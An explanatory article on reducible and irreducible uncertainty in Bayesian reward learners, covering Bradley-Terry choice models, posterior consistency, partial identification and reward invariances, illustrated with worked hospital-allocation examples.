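# Reducible and irreducible uncertainty about values in reward learners

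## What does it mean for a reward learner to be uncertain about values?

A reward learner is a computer system that infers what people value from their choices, comparisons or corrections. It represents these values as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or course of action, with higher numbers for what people value more. A programmer can write this rule by hand for a board game, giving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is often infeasible for tasks like giving medical advice or running a household, so engineers estimate the rule from human behaviour instead.

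The most familiar application is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in training chat assistants. Annotators read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which two models were asked who is president of South Africa. One replied "Jacob Zuma", the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator preferred the second reply. Training fits a reward function that tends to score preferred replies higher. Developers then use its scores to adjust the language model.

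Most such systems fit a single reward function, but a Bayesian reward learner keeps many and assigns each a probability. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) connects this approach to three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. For a Bayesian reward learner, uncertainty about values is the spread of probability over candidate reward functions. Some of that spread disappears as the learner receives answers, but some may never disappear.

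### From an answer to a probability

The calculation needs a choice model, an assumed link between a reward function and the probability of each answer a person might give. The link has to be probabilistic because people slip, hesitate and change their minds. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is the reward function, the probability that a person picks option A over option B is

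P(A over B | r) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the gap r(A) − r(B) affects the probability of choosing A. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. People who fit the model therefore choose almost at random between options with nearly equal rewards and rarely pick one that is much worse. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) multiplies every reward by a "rationality" parameter, β. At β = 0 people answer at random, and as β grows their answers become almost perfectly consistent. The paper uses the same formula for comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, changing mainly the set of options the person is assumed to choose from.

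The prior is the probability the learner gives each reward function before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given reward function is right. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two for each reward function, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. Suppose a household robot gives a prior of 0.5 to its new owner being a tea lover and 0.5 to the owner being a coffee lover. Tea lovers ask for tea on nine mornings out of ten, and coffee lovers on three out of ten. One request for tea then has a likelihood of 0.9 if the owner is a tea lover and 0.3 if the owner is a coffee lover. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the posterior probability that the owner is a tea lover is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

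### Three hypotheses about a scarce treatment

Values are harder to learn than preferences about drinks. An assistant that advises a hospital on which patients should get a scarce treatment might learn from people's answers to questions about pairs of patients. Researchers already collect such data. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including life-years to be gained, number of child dependents and time on the waiting list. The researchers then estimated each participant's priorities with a Bradley-Terry model that had one weight per feature.

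Suppose the assistant's candidates have come down to three:

- H1: the value of a treatment is the number of life-years it adds.
- H2: the worst-off patient has priority, even where somebody else would gain more years.
- H3: the same as H1 for every case people can be asked about, but different for lives centuries ahead.

H1 and H3 can disagree about how to use a drug that becomes less effective with use. A hospital can prescribe it freely now or restrict it so that it still works in three hundred years. H1 might count the later life-years in full and H3 hardly at all. The example assumes that H1 and H3 assign the same reward differences between options in all cases that people can be asked about. The same ranking would not be enough for them to match on today's patients, because the reward differences could still vary, and the Bradley-Terry probabilities would then differ too.

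The priors are 0.4 for H1, 0.4 for H2 and 0.2 for H3. The first question concerns patient A, who would gain many years, and patient B, who is worse off and would gain fewer. Suppose A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's under H1 and H3, and 1.39 lower under H2. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.8 under H1 and H3, and 0.2 under H2. The person answers "A".

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of "A" | Product | Posterior |
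|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (life-years) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| H2 (worst off) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| H3 (as H1, except the far future) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The products add up to 0.56, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. H2 has dropped from 0.4 to 0.14. H1 is still twice as probable as H3, since the update multiplied both by 0.8. The answer "B" would have multiplied both by 0.2 and also left the ratio unchanged. After a second "A" to a similar question, the posterior is 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32. If most answers continue to be "A", H1 approaches two-thirds and H3 one-third. H3 gains probability because it shares H1's predictions about the present. The two differ only about the far future, which the learner has not observed, so the odds between them stay at two to one.

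### Three things that go by the name "irreducible"

Writers on uncertainty use the word "irreducible" for at least three situations, and the difference affects what a designer should do about each.

One is randomness in single answers. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of their kidney comparisons within and across sessions. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same case around 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the considerations conflicted. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern. In the larger of its two experiments, people's answers were at least 99 per cent consistent on pairs where almost everyone agreed and 86 to 88 per cent consistent on contested pairs. This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, since it makes answers noisier when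 the reward gap is small.

Noise in a person's answers permanently limits how well an assistant can predict the next one. Even an assistant certain of H1 could do no better than 80 per cent on the question above. The noise does not limit what the assistant can learn about the reward function in the same way, because the errors average out over many answers. Each "A" multiplies the odds of H1 over H2 by four and each "B" divides them by four, and if H1 is right, the "A"s will outnumber the "B"s about four to one. However, Keswani and colleagues found that some participants had moved to a simpler decision rule over the sessions, taking fewer features into account, while others seemed to vary at random. A choice model that counts every reversal as noise will give wrong estimates for people whose way of deciding has changed.

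Averaging does not help when hypotheses agree on the probability of every possible observation. Such hypotheses are observationally equivalent. In statistics, the "identified set" contains all the hypotheses that remain compatible with unlimited data of a given kind. If H1 is right and the data consist of answers about present-day patients, the identified set contains H1 and H3. The problem also arises outside this invented case. Bajgar and colleagues point out that several reward functions can explain a person's behaviour equally well, even in the limit of many demonstrations.

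Some equivalences of this kind are harmless. Adding 10 to every reward changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities, as Liu and colleagues note, nor any recommendation between two options. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies a similar redundancy inside neural networks, where swapping two neurons changes the list of parameters but not the function the network computes. The equivalence of H1 and H3 is more serious because the assistant may one day have to advise on the drug that loses its power, and the two hypotheses would then lead it to recommend opposite policies.

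The remaining sense concerns questions that may have no correct answer. Boerstler and colleagues describe a doctor who one day puts an equitable spread of resources across hospitals ahead of the number of patients treated, and the next day says the opposite, although nothing relevant has changed. They remark that an observer would not know which policy the doctor really prefers, "if either". The doctor may have no preference to discover, rather than one obscured by noise or missing data. The two policies may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from a tie. If two patients have exactly equal claims, one extra month of expected life for patient A gives A the stronger claim, but if their claims are incomparable, the extra month need not do so.

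A Bradley-Terry learner cannot represent two options as incomparable, because it assigns each a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ordered. If answers keep splitting evenly, it will settle on a reward difference of zero and treat the options as tied. The danger is that it becomes certain of a tie when the options are incomparable, whereas under observational equivalence it remains explicitly uncertain. Whether lasting moral disagreement between people is a sign that no correct answer exists is also disputed, and even splits in a dataset do not settle the question.

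### Why the standard labels fit badly

Machine learning has standard terms for two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them with two guesses between "head" and "tail". The outcome of a coin flip is aleatorically uncertain (from the Latin for dice) because even the best model can give only probabilities. The meaning of the Swahili word *kichwa*, which is either "head" or "tail", is epistemically uncertain to someone who does not speak the language. That person may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but could look the word up in a dictionary. In this usage, epistemic uncertainty is both the part that comes from ignorance and the part that more information can reduce.

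In reward learning, aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the answers, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the reward function. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, makes this distinction explicit. It classifies the random noise in each comparison label as aleatoric. Because it treats the reward function as fixed, it classifies all uncertainty about that function as epistemic and attributes it to limited feedback.

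That description is right for H1 against H2, but only half right for H1 against H3. The doubt between H1 and H3 is epistemic because it comes from ignorance. One of the hypotheses may be true, and somebody who knew which would have no doubt left. But further answers about present-day patients won't reduce this doubt, and irreducibility is supposed to be the mark of aleatoric uncertainty. Questions without a correct answer fit no better, because they involve no hidden fact to be ignorant of and no random process.

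*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the conflict is general. In its example, a hidden fair coin determines the label in region 1 but has no influence on region 0, where the labels are separate coin flips. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, the information that the hidden coin carries about the prediction, stays at one bit however large the dataset grows, and the aleatoric part is zero. A single observation from region 1 removes all the uncertainty. No classification can therefore equate epistemic uncertainty both with that measure and with the part that vanishes with more training data. Region 0 corresponds to the hospital's present patients and region 1 to the patients three centuries from now.

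Young replaces the pair of labels with three: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. This matters in practice because the common way of estimating epistemic uncertainty can miss the third kind completely. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles, groups of models that differ in their random starting points, as the predominant method for reward models. The spread of their predictions serves as the estimate. In Young's experiment with a noisy version of the two regions, the true epistemic term stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information), while the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training because its members all converged on the same hedged prediction. Young also shows that in linear models, when the training data do not determine the prediction, the spread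 depends on the scale of the random starting values. The predictions of an ensemble of reward models about the far future might therefore agree or differ for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Some researchers who use the two labels don't treat them as absolute. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that what "reducible" means depends on the setting. Two groups of data points may overlap when a model sees only one feature of each point, which looks like randomness, but separate cleanly once it sees another. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss, which is more predictable to anyone who knows the coin's full physical state. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) adds that reducibility depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

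Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, turn this dependence into a definition. They fix a loss function (a measure of how bad each mistake is), a learning method and a policy for acquiring data. The irreducible part is the uncertainty expected to remain after infinitely many observations under that policy, and the reducible part is the rest. Uncertainty can be measured by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. In the hospital example, the prior of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.52 bits. Suppose the learner gets unlimited answers about present-day patients and the convergence theorems apply. Under the prior, it has a 0.4 chance of becoming certain of H2, which leaves no uncertainty, and a 0.6 chance of ending with odds of two to one for H1 over H3, which leaves 0.92 bits. The irreducible part is therefore 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.55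 bits, and the remaining 0.97 bits are reducible.

The loss function matters as much as the data. If the assistant will advise only on patients alive today, H1 and H3 always recommend the same treatment, and a loss function that penalizes only bad recommendations assigns zero loss to the 0.55 bits of uncertainty.

### Irreducible through which channel?

Every figure in that calculation assumes a feedback channel, meaning the kind of answer the learner can receive. Uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a channel, when no observation the learner could get through that channel would reduce it. Adding a new channel can therefore make irreducible uncertainty reducible.

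Suppose annotators are forced to choose between two options and split evenly. Each may have a weak, wavering opinion, or each may find the pair impossible to rank and pick at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these possibilities. Letting people abstain makes the share of abstentions directly observable, and asking the same people again shows how much of the disagreement between them is stable. But the paper acknowledges that an abstention may reflect a tie, a refusal or incomparability, so the abstention rate measures how often people decline to rank two options, not why.

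Inferring from choices alone that people prefer the option they choose more than half the time requires an assumption about the shape of the noise in their choices. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that data on how long people take to choose often make that assumption unnecessary.

A channel would help distinguish H1 from H3 if it carried trustworthy answers about lives centuries ahead. Suppose a question about the distant future had the answer "A" with probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H3. A single "A" would move the odds of H1 to H3 from 2:1 to 8:1, even if any number of ordinary answers had left them unchanged. Such questions could be rare. Young calculates that a small share of observations from the informative region is enough in the long run, though a budget of n observations achieves almost nothing unless that share is at least about one in n. Trustworthiness is the harder condition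 to meet. The update is valid only if the choice model still holds for the distant future, that is, if people's answers depend on what they value in the way the formula assumes. If no obtainable kind of answer meets that condition, the odds stay at the prior's 2:1 whichever channel the learner uses.

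## When does the posterior settle on one reward function?

If H1 is true, enough answers about present-day patients will drive the hospital assistant's probability for H2 to zero. They will never do the same for H3. Statisticians study the conditions for this kind of learning under the name posterior consistency. A posterior is consistent at a hypothesis if, whenever that hypothesis is true, the learner's probability for it and its close neighbours approaches 1 as data accumulate. In symbols, let θ₀ be the true reward function, x₁, …, xₙ the first n answers, and U any neighbourhood of θ₀, meaning all the reward functions within some small distance of it. The posterior is consistent at θ₀ if

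P(θ in U | x₁, …, xₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

with probability 1 when the answers come from θ₀. The neighbourhood is there for cases where the candidates form a continuum, like the feature weights in the kidney study, because a single point in a continuum usually has probability zero. For a short list such as H1, H2 and H3, consistency at H1 means simply that the probability of H1 approaches 1.

Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, describe consistency as an outside check on Bayesian updating, in which someone who knew the true value could confirm that the learner would get close to it with enough observations. Consistency also means that the data eventually outweigh the learner's prior.

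### How many answers it takes

The speed of learning follows from Bayes' theorem. Each answer multiplies the odds of H1 over H2 by a likelihood ratio, so on a logarithmic scale each answer adds a term:

log odds after n answers = log prior odds + Σ log [P(xᵢ | H1) / P(xᵢ | H2)]

In the earlier question, the answer "A" has probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2. Each "A" therefore adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the log odds of H1 over H2, and each "B" subtracts 1.39. If H1 is true, the average gain is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats per answer. By the law of large numbers, the observed average approaches 0.83 over many answers, so the odds grow roughly like e^(0.83n), where n is the number of answers. Odds of 1000 to 1 correspond to ln 1000 = 6.91 nats. The assistant gave H1 and H2 equal priors, so it needs about 6.91 / 0.83 ≈ 8 answers to reach those odds.

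That is an average. Each answer shifts the odds by a factor of four, so the assistant passes 1000 to 1 once "A" answers outnumber "B" answers by five (4⁵ = 1024). Five answers are enough if all are "A", but a few early "B"s can double that number.

The expected log-likelihood ratio is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence of H2 from H1. It is never negative, and it is zero only if each answer has the same probability under both hypotheses. Its value can depend on which hypothesis is true. In the household robot example, a tea lover asks for tea with probability 0.9 and a coffee lover with probability 0.3. Starting from even odds, the robot needs about nine mornings to reach odds of 1000 to 1 in favor of the true hypothesis if the person is a tea lover, but only about seven if the person is a coffee lover, because a tea lover rarely asks for coffee.

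| Probability of "A" under the true hypothesis and its rival | Nats per answer | Answers needed for 1000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 against 0.05 | 2.65 | about 3 |
| 0.8 against 0.2 | 0.83 | about 8 |
| 0.65 against 0.35 | 0.19 | about 37 |
| 0.55 against 0.45 | 0.02 | about 340 |
| 0.8 against 0.8 (H1 against H3) | 0 | no number is enough |

Learning slows down sharply towards the bottom of the table. In the Bradley-Terry model, suppose one hypothesis puts A ahead by a small reward gap g and the other puts B ahead by the same gap. Each answer then provides about g²/2 nats of evidence, so halving the gap quadruples the number of answers needed. A case that is a close call under both hypotheses can still separate them given enough answers, unless they agree on it exactly.

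### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

With a finite list of hypotheses, the probability of each false hypothesis shrinks relative to that of the true one, at a rate that depends on the false hypothesis. Convergence is harder to guarantee with an infinite collection, because it can contain false hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, and there may be enough of them that their combined probability doesn't shrink to zero. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the first general result on convergence in 1949.

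*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full statement and proof. Suppose the true parameter is drawn at random from the prior, and the data are drawn independently from the distribution that this parameter implies. Suppose also that the model is identifiable, meaning that different parameters always imply different distributions. Then, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter.

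The proof starts from the fact that in an infinite run of answers, the long-run frequencies equal the probabilities of the answers. No two parameters share the same probabilities, so the frequencies identify one parameter. With infinite data, the learner could therefore determine whether θ is in U, for any set U. The posterior probability of U after n answers is the learner's estimate of that yes-or-no result from partial information. A standard theorem about martingales (sequences of estimates that change only as information arrives) ensures that the estimates converge to the result. Most of Miller's proof is devoted to the technical point that the rule leading from infinite data to the parameter is mathematically well behaved.

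The theorem's weakness is its assumption that the truth is drawn from the prior. It guarantees consistency only at "almost every" parameter, as measured by the prior, so it guarantees nothing about a set of parameters to which the prior gives probability zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this with an agent who is certain in advance that a parameter equals 0. This agent will never learn any other value, yet the theorem still holds, because all the other values together have prior probability zero. Likewise, an assistant that gave H2 a prior of exactly zero would still give it probability zero however many people put the worst-off patient first.

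The importance of these exceptions depends on the size of the model. If every hypothesis on a finite list has a positive prior, there are no exceptions. For a model with eight weights, Miller's argument allows a prior that spreads some probability everywhere, and the exceptions then have zero volume, like a line drawn through a room. But nobody can tell from the theorem whether a particular set of weights is among them. When the parameter has infinitely many dimensions, the exceptions can be numerous even under a sensible-looking prior, as the statistician David Freedman showed in 1963. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, recounts Freedman's later result that for most pairs of a truth and a prior, in a topological sense of "most", the posterior keeps shifting its probability and never settles. A reward function that may take any shape over all possible outcomes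 is an infinite-dimensional parameter.

### Schwartz's two conditions

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz published conditions for consistency that apply to one particular truth, without an exceptional set. According to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), her approach guarantees consistency at every point that meets them.

One condition is that, for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is less than δ. When δ is small, these hypotheses predict the answers almost as well as the truth does. If there are finitely many hypotheses, it is enough for the true one to have positive prior probability.

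The other condition is that the data can separate the truth from everything outside its neighbourhood. There must be a statistical test whose error rate goes to zero as the data accumulate, both when the truth holds and in the worst case among the distant rivals. For H1 against H2, one such test declares H1 if more than half of the answers are "A". After nine answers, this test is wrong about 2 per cent of the time, whichever hypothesis is true.

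Choi and Ramamoorthi's version of the proof shows why the argument needs both prior support and separability. The posterior probability of a wrong region is a fraction. Its denominator averages the likelihood of all hypotheses relative to the truth, and prior support keeps this average from shrinking exponentially fast. Its numerator takes the same average over the wrong region alone, and separability makes it shrink exponentially. The fraction therefore goes to zero exponentially, as it did for H2. To their surprise, they also constructed a model whose posterior is consistent but converges more slowly.

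Schwartz's conditions are sufficient for consistency but not necessary. In Kleijn's example, a quantity always falls within an interval of known width but unknown location. Moving the interval even slightly makes some possible observations impossible, so the divergence is infinite. No prior therefore satisfies the support condition, but the posterior still concentrates on the true location.

Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, use Schwartz's theorem to find where learning can fail. Prior support alone makes the posterior concentrate on the true distribution of the data, so a reward learner's predictions of people's answers will become correct. If its reward function stays wrong, some reward function far from the true one must predict the same answers, either exactly or in the limit. They argue that the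 limiting case is highly implausible in models with finitely many parameters, because it requires probability densities with ever faster oscillations that happen to match the truth. The main concern in such models is therefore an exact match.

The theorems so far assume that all the data come from the same distribution, but a reward learner usually asks a different question each time. Choi and Ramamoorthi give an example of independent but differently distributed data for which the analogue of Doob's theorem fails. A similar failure occurs in the hospital example if the reward gap shrinks quickly enough from one question to the next. Suppose the gap in the k-th question is 1/k, in opposite directions under H1 and H2. The whole infinite series then supplies about 0.78 nats on average, less than the single question with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the posterior never settles even though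 every answer carries some information.

In *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*, Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026) prove consistency in a better-behaved setting, where the decision-maker's circumstances follow a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. Their proof that the decision-maker's estimates of long-run cost converge still assumes that the model contains the truth and that the truth is identifiable.

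### What happens when two hypotheses predict the same answers

H1 and H3 violate identifiability. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, group observationally equivalent parameters into classes and show that the data carry information only about which class is the right one. Within a class, the posterior probabilities keep the proportions they had in the prior. For the assistant, this gives

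P(H1 | data) = P(H1 or H3 | data) × P(H1 | H1 or H3)

If people do judge present-day cases by life-years, the first factor rises from 0.6 towards 1. The second factor stays at 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 however many answers the assistant receives, so the probability of H1 tends to 2/3 and that of H3 to 1/3. If H2 is true, its probability goes to 1, because no other hypothesis is in its class.

The effect of the prior becomes visible when several assistants with different priors receive the same answers:

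| Prior for H1, H2, H3 | Posterior once "A" leads by five | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.666, 0.001, 0.333 | 0.667, 0, 0.333 |
| 0.04, 0.94, 0.02 | 0.657, 0.015, 0.328 | 0.667, 0, 0.333 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.333, 0.001, 0.666 | 0.333, 0, 0.667 |
| 0.59, 0.40, 0.01 | 0.983, 0.001, 0.017 | 0.983, 0, 0.017 |

The assistant in the second row began almost certain of H2 but ends up agreeing with the one in the first row. The assistants in the first and third rows gave H2 the same prior but will permanently disagree about H1 and H3. Such disagreement could not happen in an identifiable model. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* uses Doob's theorem to show that two agents with different priors converge on the same beliefs in such a model. The assistant in the last row is 98 per cent sure of H1, although no answer has counted against H3.

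Learning from demonstrations has the same limit, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that no estimation method can remove it. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning. When an agent has explored only part of its environment, infinitely many assignments of long-run value to actions fit what it has seen, and the posterior remains spread over a large region. Further exploration can resolve that uncertainty, but further questions about present-day patients cannot separate H1 from H3.

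### The general result

Econometricians call a parameter partially identified if unlimited data narrow it down to a set but not to a point. Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, traces the Bayesian treatment to a 1998 paper by Dale Poirier. It splits the unknowns into a part λ that the data inform directly and a part θ that affects the data only through λ, if at all. The posterior then factorises:

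p(λ, θ | data) = p(λ | data) × p(θ | λ)

For the hospital, λ is the rule behind people's answers about present-day patients, and θ is how much lives centuries from now count. As data accumulate, the first factor concentrates on the true λ. The second factor is part of the prior and never changes. Paul Gustafson worked out many examples of this limit in papers from 2005 onwards. In 2012, Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide proved that the posterior converges to this limit, in the strong sense that the two come to agree on the probability of every event. Jiang extends the result to models that do not split this cleanly and to learners that have only certain averages of the data, not its full distribution. In the limit, the posterior gives zero probability to everything outside the identified set, and the prior determines the probabilities inside it.

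Florens and Simoni, like Poirier, distinguish two senses in which data can be uninformative about θ. Once λ is known, the data provide no more information about θ. But before λ is known, the data can still change the probability of θ if the prior links θ to λ. The probability of H3 could rise from 0.2 to 1/3 without any evidence about the far future because the prior linked discounting the far future to counting life-years today.

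The same thing happens on a continuous scale. Suppose that a life-year three centuries ahead counts for w times as much as one today, with w anywhere between 0 and 1, and that people's answers about present-day patients do not depend on w. With a uniform prior, the range from 0.05 to 0.95 has 90 per cent of the probability. This range, called a credible interval, will never get narrower, however many answers the learner receives. A prior concentrated near 1 is more misleading, because someone who sees only the final interval could think the answers had made it narrow. If the prior density is 20w¹⁹, 90 per cent of the probability lies above 0.89 both before the first answer and after a million.

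In the cases Moon and Schorfheide analysed, Bayesian credible sets for a partially identified parameter are smaller than classical confidence sets in large samples. A 90 per cent confidence set has to include the true value in at least 90 per cent of repeated studies, whatever that value is. Here, the usual confidence set for w would cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The credible interval from 0.05 to 0.95 is smaller, and it would miss a true w of 0.98 in every study.

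A preference for simple hypotheses does not solve the problem. Jiang and Li (2015), in *On Bayesian Oracle Properties*, consider an average whose true value is 0.1, but which the data can only place between −0.1 and 0.3. One model fixes the average at 0, while its competitors allow a range of values. The simple model is wrong but compatible with all the data, and a prior that penalises complexity heavily enough will make the posterior settle on it. They recommend averaging over all the compatible models instead of picking one. H3 is H1 with an added exception, so a learner that kept only its simplest or most probable hypothesis would discard H3. Simplicity may be a good reason to favour H1, but the designer builds that reason into the prior, and people's answers are not evidence for or against it.

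### Learning the set instead of the value

A learner can also ask which hypotheses remain possible, without asking how probable each one is, and data can answer that question. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) studies models in which people choose from a finite list of responses, as they do in reward learning. The method places a prior on the probability of each response in each set of circumstances. It then draws response probabilities from the posterior and computes, for each draw, the set of parameter values compatible with them, called the identified set. Because response probabilities are identifiable, the influence of their prior fades as data accumulate. Tamer and Walker prove that the posterior for the identified set then concentrates on the true set, provided that the model is correct and that small changes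 in the response probabilities produce only small changes in the set. They tested the method on simulated yes-or-no choices over two periods, in which earlier choices influenced later ones. As the number of simulated people grew from 100 to 2,000, the posterior concentrated more closely around the true set.

In the hospital example, the identified set is either {H1, H3} or {H2}. If people judge present-day cases by life-years, the probability of {H1, H3} goes to 1 for all four priors in the table. Assistants that never agree on how probable H1 is relative to H3 will still agree that the answers rule out neither.

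Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, compare inference about the identified set with inference about the parameter itself. Their credible sets for the identified set have the right classical coverage in large samples and require no prior on the parameter. Credible sets for the parameter lack that coverage, because the prior continues to matter however large the sample. Liao and Simoni still see a use for a prior on the parameter, since it can carry real information from historical data, experience or earlier surveys. It affects only which parts of the identified set seem more likely, not where the set ends. On this view, the assistant's odds of two to one are informative if they summarise what philosophers and the public have said about distant generations, but if a programmer chose them for convenience, they are not,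 and no number of answers about kidneys will improve them.

Reporting only the set {H1, H3} avoids that dependence, but the set alone doesn't determine a recommendation for the hospital, because H1 and H3 imply opposite policies for the drug that loses its power. The assistant can reach a recommendation from the two-to-one odds by weighing them against what is at stake. To reach one from the set alone, it would need a further rule, such as one for deciding with several priors at once.

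A posterior can also concentrate on a wrong reward function if the true one is not among the hypotheses. It then typically settles on the candidate with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, with as much apparent certainty as if that candidate were right. Tamer and Walker's method can detect some of these cases, because the posterior probability that no parameter value fits goes to 1 if the data clearly contradict the model. However, a wrong model that predicts every observable answer correctly will pass this check.

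## What can behaviour never reveal about a reward function?

In the hospital example, H3 matched H1 because of an invented exception about the far future. No such exception is necessary, since for every reward function, infinitely many others lead to exactly the same behaviour. Researchers have worked out which reward functions are equivalent in this way by studying inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from somebody's sequence of decisions. At each step the person is in some state, takes an action and moves to a next state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of these moves. Here each move has its own reward, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected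 return.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function would leave even unlimited data of a given kind unchanged. Its results assume that the learner knows the choice model.

### Constants and scale

Adding 10 to every reward does not change a single choice between two patients. But in a sequence, the constant is added at every step, so longer courses of action gain more from it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid on which each step loses the agent 1 point until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. If the reward for every step rises by 2, each step earns 1 point, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

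If annotators compare only segments of equal length, a constant added to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount and leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot show whether the task is to reach the goal or to avoid it, but comparisons between segments of unequal length would. If each step is worth −1, a two-step segment scores 1 point more than a three-step segment, and people choose the shorter one with probability 0.73. If each step is worth +1, that probability falls to 0.27.

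Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is less dangerous, because it preserves the ranking of all policies. If the learner knows the rationality parameter β, which sets how noisy the choices are, it can infer the size of the reward gaps from the error rate. If β is unknown, the learner can't recover the scale, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same choice probabilities.

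Perfectly consistent answers can reveal less about a reward function than noisy ones. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, where refusing gives 0. Its expected reward is 0.5, so it is worth taking. If the prize is 9, the expected reward is −0.5 and refusing is better. A person who never makes mistakes ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing in both cases, so their comparisons of outcomes cannot show whether to gamble. A noisy person's comparisons can, because how often they prefer winning to refusing depends on the size of the prize. If β, which sets how reliably they choose the better outcome, is 0.1, they prefer winning with probability 0.75 when the prize is 11 and 0.71 when it is 9. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Asking people to choose between the gamble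 itself and refusing is a safer way to get it.

### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a less obvious change, potential shaping. It uses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state and zero to final states. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

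Each move's reward gains the discounted potential Φ of the state it leads to and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The intermediate terms cancel along any course of action, so the return changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every course from that start.

Suppose a surgeon can operate on a newly admitted patient at once or stabilise the patient first. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 2 for an admitted patient, 8 for a stabilised one and 0 once treatment is over.

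| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Operating at once | 6 | 6 + 0 − 2 = 4 |
| Stabilising | 0 | 0 + 7.2 − 2 = 5.2 |
| Operating on a stable patient | 8 | 8 + 0 − 8 = 0 |
| Return from operating at once | 6 | 4 |
| Return from stabilising first | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 5.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 5.2 |

Stabilising first is better by 1.2 in both columns, so a surgeon whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula does it 77 per cent of the time under either reward function. In the original, stabilising has value only as a means to a better operation, whereas in the shaped version all the value lies in stabilising and the later operation adds nothing. The surgeon's behaviour cannot show whether stabilising is a means or an end.

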